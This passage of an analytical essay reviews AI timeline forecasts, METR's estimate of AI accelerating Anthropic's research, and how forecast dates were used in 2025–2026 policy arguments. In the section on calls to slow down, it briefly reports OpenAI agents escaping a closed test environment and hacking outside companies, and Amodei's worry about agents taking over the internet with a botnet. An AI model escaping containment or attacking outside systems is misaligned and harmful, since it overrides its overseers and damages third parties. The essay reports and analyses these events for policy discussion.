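Cotra says that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, slightly lower than the number Cotra starts from. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026.

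That acceleration also puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the contribution was behind schedule when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025.

The group's new forecasts estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work.

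They used several simple extrapolations as well as their full model:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the exponential growth in staff reports of how much AI helps | mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the extra help from each index point | July or December 2027 |
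| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software feedback loop | sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The research-taste extrapolation gives two dates, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its settings. The index-point method gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago. Davidson's model forecasts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can drive an intelligence explosion by improving software alone.

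Most of these dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation graph all describe Anthropic over about the same period. If that period was unusual, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different settings, and each run produces a possible history of AI progress. For the filtered model, it kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. The median arrival date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. When it also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth was slower in the runs that passed both tests.

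This is a standard way to learn from new data if the model is basically right. However, the surviving runs were very unlikely under the model, and they may match the new number for the wrong reasons. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model but could not reach strong conclusions. For their own forecast, they adopted 2027 as a whole rather than the model's February date.

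### AI that fails at whole projects

AI looks less impressive when tested directly as an independent researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models failed to match it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

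These findings are compatible with METR's. A researcher who chooses the question, notices misleading results and lets AI do the rest can work much faster, even if the AI would fail alone. METR also found that AI was not yet making major contributions without people. Epoch AI's test is harsher than it looks because it compares models with one human success, and many human researchers given the same problem would presumably have failed too. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better than those in either study.

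The tests are stronger evidence against the 2027 date for SAR, since a company could not rely on AI alone if experts rejected the results. They also fit poorly with the filtered model's typical run, in which AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's. The tests covered only two questions and one training method, which is too little to refute that, but they measure the disputed skill more directly than a benchmark index does.

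### An earlier date or an explosion

Tom Davidson, who added the feedback loop to Cotra's biological anchors model in 2023, thinks people are drawing two conclusions from METR's assessment, each of which needs its own evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

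An explosion needs a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson divides it into three links:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** A moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in labour, so he thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** Some economists expected a shortage of computing for experiments to cancel almost all the benefit of extra labour. A doubled pace without faster growth in computing rules that out, in his view, but a shortage could still take effect later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.
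- **More effort produces more capable AI.** Some of the recent progress came because improvements were easier to find than before, especially in reinforcement learning. He now thinks this link is a little stronger.

The argument about the second link assumes that METR is right about the cause. Someone who firmly expects computing to be the bottleneck could instead take the doubled pace as a reason to suspect that nostalgebraist's explanation is correct. The acceleration would then provide less evidence about the first link and more about the third, because the same effort would have produced better results.

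SAR could arrive early without an explosion. The simplest extrapolation in the table continues the recent pace without further acceleration and still gives 2027. So the forecast could be right about the year even if nostalgebraist is right about the cause. Davidson adds that automating research would make progress two to three times faster even if it did not keep accelerating, and he thinks society could not handle that. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project and says it could still go either way.

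### How far one measurement should move a date

METR's findings did not surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who expected little acceleration are probably wise to revise their views substantially, but that needing to do so shows they made a mistake earlier. He revised his own views only slightly.

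He warns against complacency, writing that "we are running out of time", but also against treating the extrapolation as settled, because the estimates could be wrong, progress could meet a bottleneck, the effects could be smaller than expected, and people could stop the laboratories. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers the central finding significant despite its limits, because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims in the assessment, but also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

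How far someone should revise their estimate depends on where they started. Someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's 4% should move to even odds only if METR's findings were 24 times more likely with a real 1.7-fold acceleration than without one. A partly redacted estimate with so many possible readings is probably not such strong evidence. But there were reasons to doubt the 4%, since it came from a model that its authors had corrected repeatedly, and Anthropic's own figures already pointed higher. Someone who started at 30% would reach even odds if the findings were only a little more than twice as likely with the acceleration as without it.

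Even a firm belief in the acceleration does not settle the date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if METR's central estimate is right and 15% if it is wrong. The overall chance is about 29% if the analyst has 30% confidence in the estimate, and about 47% at 70% confidence. That difference would be large for a government choosing between expensive precautions, but it would not justify treating 2027 as a deadline. Precautions that are worthwhile at a 10% chance would be worth taking in either case.

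METR studied only one company. This matters less for estimating the earliest possible date of SAR, because a single company could build it first. It is a serious weakness for explaining the acceleration, because Anthropic may have changed its training methods, hired well or released an unusually large model during the same twelve months. A similar study of OpenAI would help to separate these causes from the effect of AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's assessment, gave only about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027. That milestone is not identical to SAR, but the forecast differs sharply from the filtered model's median of February 2027, and it should be clear within a few months which was closer.

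## Dates used as arguments for policy, 2025–2026

Well before METR's assessment, politicians and company leaders were citing forecast dates for AI milestones to argue for and against policies. The table lists forecasts from four of these arguments.

| Speaker | Forecast | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ursula von der Leyen, May 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | A more flexible EU budget |
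| Dario Amodei, June 2025 | AI could fundamentally change the world by mid-2027 | No ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| David Sacks, August 2025 | Predictions of a rapid take-off were wrong | Few new rules for AI |
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents could become able to take over the internet by September 2027 | Slower AI development |

Some of these policies depended on the forecast much more than others did.

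### The European Commission's date of 2026

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, Ursula von der Leyen (2025) argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission, which she leads, now expected this in 2026. According to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said that the EU had allocated 90% of the money in advance, in a plan from 2019 and 2020, and that its flexible funds came to less than 4%.

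Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier, when she said only that "some expect" such models within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May, the Commission had adopted that forecast as its own.

After a lengthy process, critics got the Commission to disclose its sources for the claim, which were statements by Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the claim and seek impartial evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) later put the number of signatories above 200. In the copy of the letter posted by peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the scientists called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by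 profit-motive and ideology". They also warned that the Commission was helping to inflate a speculative bubble (The National, 2025) and feared for the credibility of its work on AI regulation (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*).

The scientists were right to question the Commission's sources, because all three executives run companies that gain when people expect rapid progress. Their agreement was therefore little stronger as evidence than one opinion. The Commission could have cited METR's measurements or the AI Impacts survey, which put high-level machine intelligence in 2047. But the scientists also faulted the executives for lacking "formal proof", which no forecast can have, whether the date it gives is early or late. According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the next 18 months, while most forecasters were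 too cautious.

Nobody can say whether the forecast came true, because it gave no rule for deciding when AI "approaches human reasoning". In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, which is more than approaching human reasoning in that field. In the same year, AI agents attempted whole research projects, and human researchers rejected the results. Someone could also defend the old date of 2050, since it was still the LEAP panel's median for AGI.

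Von der Leyen argued that nobody can plan seven years of spending around a technology that changes so unpredictably. The best evidence for this is how much forecasts change. The budget proposal therefore did not depend on the 2026 date, and a confident forecast for that year slightly weakens her case, because a government that knows what is coming can budget for it in advance.

### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

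In the same month, a committee of the US House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its budget bill. Opponents pointed out in The Washington Post that it would stop states from enforcing existing laws as well as passing new ones. Senator Ted Cruz took up the idea in the Senate. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and slow the United States in its race with China.

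Amodei replied in a *New York Times* op-ed that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as quoted by Quartz, but he gave no probability. He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a national transparency standard, which could then have superseded state laws on the same subject, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

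The op-ed's two-year forecast was striking, but a much weaker forecast would have supported its argument against the moratorium. A moratorium passed in 2025 would have lasted until 2035. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036. Even someone who halved that probability would have had a good reason not to suspend state laws for the whole period. Other opponents needed no forecast. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) cited energy demand, unemployment and psychological harm, which they thought AI was already causing.

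The same date could also support an argument against regulation. If the country that leads in 2027 will gain a lasting advantage, delays caused by regulation would do the most harm in the next two years. A short timeline therefore makes the decision more important but doesn't show which choice is better.

The moratorium did not become law. Amodei's two years end in June 2027, but he said only that AI *could* change the world by then, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong. His company's changing advice is better evidence for his argument, because his preferred policy lasted about a year and the moratorium would have had nine years left to run. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, and that Congress should override state laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's new framework. In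 a November passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei went further and said states should be free to exceed federal requirements in most areas.

### Slow progress as a reason to wait

In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said pessimists had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different skills. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he welcomed the competition between five major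 American companies but added that the situation "could change".

His observations were reasonable evidence that no rapid take-off had happened by August 2025, but poor evidence that none would happen later. In *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario, AI agents are still unreliable in mid-2025 and the take-off comes two years later, so the lack of a take-off in 2025 could not refute that forecast.

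The post was mainly about competition, but Sacks has used similar reasoning against regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he equated arguments for stronger safety measures with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance.

A forecast that AI will progress slowly, without sudden acceleration, also supports a policy of waiting for problems to appear and then responding. But that policy requires a forecast of how much warning governments will get. Political institutions can be slow to act, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Suppose it takes two years to pass a law and put it into practice. Waiting works if a danger becomes obvious three years ahead, but not if it becomes obvious only one year ahead. The absence of a take-off so far doesn't show which is more likely.

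Part of Sacks's argument now looks weaker, because AI appears to be speeding up AI development at Anthropic, according to METR's assessment. His observation about close competition is better supported, since even the AI Futures Project now expects the winning company to have only a small lead. It considers this dangerous because it doesn't expect a company with a small lead to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk.

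### The 2026 calls to slow down

Several events in 2026 made slowing AI development a mainstream proposal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists some of them. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

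A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said, in the text given by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might speed up so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it.

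Neither text commits anyone to a particular year, and the request didn't depend on one. Tools for slowing AI development are worth having if there is a modest chance of needing them and they take a long time to build. If AI progress turned out to be slow, the government would have wasted the money spent developing them but would not have held back any technology.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted companies to slow down now. His two reasons were mostly observations: AI had been advancing much faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the OpenAI agents had pursued their goal like a fanatical collective. His one dated forecast was that in 6–12 months (between March and September 2027), he worried, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds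 of billions of dollars in damage.

This forecast combines the claims that AI agents will become much more capable and that developers will not have made them much safer. Amodei gives no probability for either. His concern about self-improvement has been fairly consistent. In an earlier essay quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years away from building the next generation on its own.

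Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal therefore depends more on timing than the employees' statement does. Someone who expected dangerous AI only in 2050 could accept his whole argument and still prefer to slow down later, when there would be better models to study.

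### Fourteen days or ninety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working within the laboratories. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and pace frontier AI development more generally. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the period might grow. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January, and used the time partly to fix more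 than 18,000 security issues.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised his estimate of the proposed speed to 85.

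Häggström assumes that AI needs six more generations once self-improvement takes off. On that rough basis, six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. By Amodei's standard, Anthropic's 14 days is far too short, while the recommended 60 to 90 days might be just long enough.

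A waiting period starts when a model is finished, so a wrong forecast wouldn't make it expire too early. The forecast matters for deciding whether the delay is worthwhile.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shield themselves from competition. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argued big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had already told the laboratories that they were free to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted product liability, not official approval, to discipline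 AI companies.

Some people who want more regulation than Sacks does also distrust those giving the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials were treating AI executives as a political liability.

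Sacks's charge has little to do with dates. Amodei could be right about 2027 and still propose rules that favour Anthropic, so it makes more sense to examine each rule. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue, so Sacks has a point about audits unless the law exempts small developers. A waiting period, by contrast, hurts the company with the best model most, because it can't use that model to help build the next one while competitors catch up.

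Sacks's objection about custom models applies only if the law covers them, and Amodei proposed legislation for frontier AI. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. If lawmakers extended the rules to those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

Amodei agrees that companies should remain liable for harm, but thinks liability isn't enough. Courts usually award damages after the harm has happened, which is little help if the harm is a catastrophe that the company could never pay for.

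The laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in late September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### A plan with 2040 in its title

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) recommends a much longer delay. Its Plan A is an international deal to postpone superintelligence until 2040. All AI research would be public, so that governments could see what companies were doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together.

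The plan takes the form of a scenario, like *AI 2027*, but for a different reason. Larsen and colleagues think most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, so they tested their own this way. They present the plan's adoption as a recommendation and only its effects as predictions, so 2040 is a target. Readers who remember the confusion over *AI 2027* could easily mistake it for a new forecast set 13 years later.

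The group forecasts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, and it wants a deal soon because it doesn't know how much time is left. Its scenario needs specific dates, however, so the United States and China make their deal in 2029, "only in the nick of time". In November 2026, the group forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. If this is right, a deal in 2029 would come about two years too late to prevent the automation of AI research. That would invalidate the scenario's schedule but not the case for a deal.

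Plan A depends on the forecast more than the employees' request does. It would delay the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence by years and require rival governments to inspect each other's research. Someone who gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 could reasonably support building the tools for a slowdown while rejecting a deal on this scale.

### Leicht on forecasts without influence

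In *Powerless Predictions*, an essay he wrote a month after *AI 2027*, Anton Leicht asks why people who forecast AI so well have so little influence on policy. He thinks the forecasts usually get the general direction right. In his view, some people make detailed forecasts and others campaign for laws, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts mean for political strategy.

He blames this gap for several failures of the safety campaigns of 2023 and 2024:

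- As AI became more valuable, governments had stronger economic reasons to promote it. Campaigners did not anticipate this, and France turned the international safety summits in another direction.
- They allied themselves too closely with one political party. The next administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI.
- They supported laws based on the amount of computing used in training, which was becoming a less precise measure of capability. This contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a California safety bill.
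- They exaggerated the near-term harm that AI could do, which cost them credibility when developers made their models reasonably hard to misuse.

Only the last two are about AI itself. A better forecast of AI capabilities would not have helped anyone predict what France would do or which party would win an election. Leicht's examples support improving political forecasting at least as much as using AI timelines.

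His remedy is based on "policy windows", short periods after a shock when new laws become possible. Since these windows close quickly, he wants each organisation to bet on one course of events and prepare for it. For example, a group that expected job losses to come first would build alliances with unions years in advance. A group that bet wrongly might become irrelevant, but another would have prepared for what happened.

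This use of forecasts depends more on the order of events than on the year. It also conflicts with titotal's advice to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty, unless many organisations make different bets. A government can't spread its risk this way because it usually has only one policy at a time.

The events of 2026 fit Leicht's idea of policy windows fairly well. According to Axios, Anthropic's April disclosure of the security flaws jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. The hacking incident in July gave Amodei one of his two main arguments. Years of published timelines had no comparable effect. But the window has so far produced only a voluntary agreement, so either the campaigners were badly prepared or a window is not enough when the government opposes new rules.

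### What a missed date costs

Sacks's post shows how opponents can use a prediction that hasn't come true. He treated the absence of a take-off as a defeat for everyone who had warned of one, including people whose dates were still years away. This can also happen to forecasters who give only probabilities. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Even if that forecast were perfectly calibrated, a campaign that told the public to expect such AI in 2027 would face a substantial risk of embarrassment.

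A forecaster should lose some credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 30% every year, and a government thinks this is as likely to be right as a 1% chance. After three years without a disaster, the government's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 26%, and its overall estimate of the chance of disaster in the next year from about 16% to 9%. A precaution worth taking at any probability above 5% would still be worth taking, but a government that had been told to expect disaster by a certain date would probably have stopped listening once that date passed.

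Amodei's prominent prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 did not come true. If September 2027 passes without an AI capable of taking over the internet, his critics will have a second example, even though he described that as a worry rather than a prediction. They could also be wrong to count it against him, because a slowdown of the kind he asked for might be the reason.

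## The argument that such forecasts are too unreliable for policy

Critics of von der Leyen and Amodei mostly disputed particular dates, but other critics object to basing policy on such forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within a given time. They do not object to these estimates as academic work or as a help to private companies.

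Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if it relies on a probability that the forecaster hasn't explained. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same standard applied to a ban on releasing open AI models, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from them.

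Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, but many of their arguments also apply to dates for AGI or superintelligence, because these too would be unprecedented.

### Past cases and the choice of a reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. This set of similar cases is called a reference class, and someone always has to choose it. For car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have chosen failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

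People have proposed estimating the likelihood of extinction through AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

AGI has no obvious reference class either, and the choice of one can change a forecast severalfold. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates this by treating every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under the rule, after *n* years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The table applies the rule to the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

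| Start counting after | Years without AGI | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| The deep learning breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 40% |
| The release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 67% |

None of these is a good forecast, because the rule uses no information about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived. But each starting year is defensible, and the data don't show which is right.

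People who forecast when AGI will arrive have decades of measurements of computing prices and benchmark scores to draw on, unlike people who forecast extinction. But these measurements don't show what computing price or benchmark score would correspond to AGI.

### A theory, as for asteroids

A good theory can give a probability for something nobody has observed. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to very large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

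Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid risk can be forecast only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it. They consider the assumptions behind brain-based forecasts, such as the biological anchors model, far weaker than those behind asteroid forecasts.

The record of Cotra's model partly supports the critics. However, because Cotra published each assumption separately instead of just guessing 2050, within five years others could trace the model's largest known error to its assumption about the speed of algorithmic progress and correct it.

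### Personal judgement and rare events

Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters can only guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts also differed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25% to 12%.

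The experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much over AGI as over extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and the experts thought it nine times as likely that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts, except never below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores differ only slightly. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion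 under another.

An overall score can hide a forecaster's habit of rating one-in-a-million risks at 1%, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this exaggeration undetectable. Someone could check only the events that the forecaster rated at 1%. If those ratings were well calibrated, the chance that none of 300 independent events would happen is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred rare events would therefore expose the habit. It would remain unclear whether a forecaster with a good record on rare floods, for example, would also be good at forecasting AI.

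Date forecasts are easier to score, because the probabilities forecasters disagree about are usually larger. About fifty independent events are enough to tell a true rate of 20% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence. AI milestones are rarely independent, so it would take more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on milestones is evidence of skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. But recent errors in forecasting AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more than AI experts, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

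### Does uncertainty favour leaving AI alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and should choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader argued that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

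Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this in their essay. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. Placing the burden there is reasonable when a policy is coercive, but it doesn't make low estimates more likely to be true. It also gives little guidance on policies that mostly involve spending, such as von der Leyen's flexible budget.

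Any long-lasting policy depends on some forecast, even if nobody states it. The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws made sense only if states would not badly need new ones before 2035. A government that refuses to consider explicit forecasts still relies on an unstated one, which nobody can check.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) applies this point to Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, arguing that they too must have some model of what will happen, since they think restrictions would probably increase the risk from AI. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also argues that a numerical forecast is useful when experts contradict each other. In the winter of 2021–22, some commentators wrote that Russia would not invade Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, before the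 invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success chosen by an employee, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for this kind of event.

Another of Hickman's examples makes a better case for using numbers, though not in the way Hickman intended. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk of extinction through AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible", nobody could have found the mistake.

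### A date for something nobody can observe

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers could not work out what to do from the date of AGI alone, even if they knew it exactly. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and transformed world politics. They expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate effect.

They find a flaw in each common type of definition:

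- **Impact.** OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This depends on the world as well as the AI. For example, AI can't fully replace medical researchers if people don't let it run large experiments on patients.
- **Inner workings.** Some researchers ask whether an AI really understands causes or plans as humans do, but this is very hard to observe.
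- **Test results.** These are easy to check, but an AI can pass a test without being useful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number, but only because the question required no more than good results in graduate exams in three subjects.

This is a good argument against tying a law to the arrival of "AGI", but a weaker one against forecasts of particular dangerous capabilities. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal could use a model that finds unknown security flaws on the day they get it. The model that Anthropic revealed in April 2026 quickly affected American policy without anyone having to agree on whether it was AGI.

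Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, which is also a timing forecast. They defend it at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they themselves rely on a reference class of technologies such as electricity and the internet. This reference class is better than any proposed for extinction, because researchers have studied in detail how such technologies spread. But people who expect an intelligence explosion deny that AI belongs in it, since electricity could not do research or help with its own deployment.

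### Their view after the progress of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main conclusion, which never depended on AI improving slowly. After GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers drawn to their thesis by that disappointment might have misunderstood it.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He distinguished self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence, and argued that none implies another. Even if an AI designed excellent drugs, for example, they would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

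He also presented measurements of reliability, which includes whether an AI agent succeeds consistently and notices its own mistakes. Over about two years, the agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why AI's benchmark scores have grown so much faster than its effect on employment.

Narayanan's doubts about AI creativity have held up less well. He said language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of insight in human science. Two months later, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, as Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan had described his ideas about creativity as hypotheses, and had also said that AI does best where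 success is easy to verify, as it is in mathematics.

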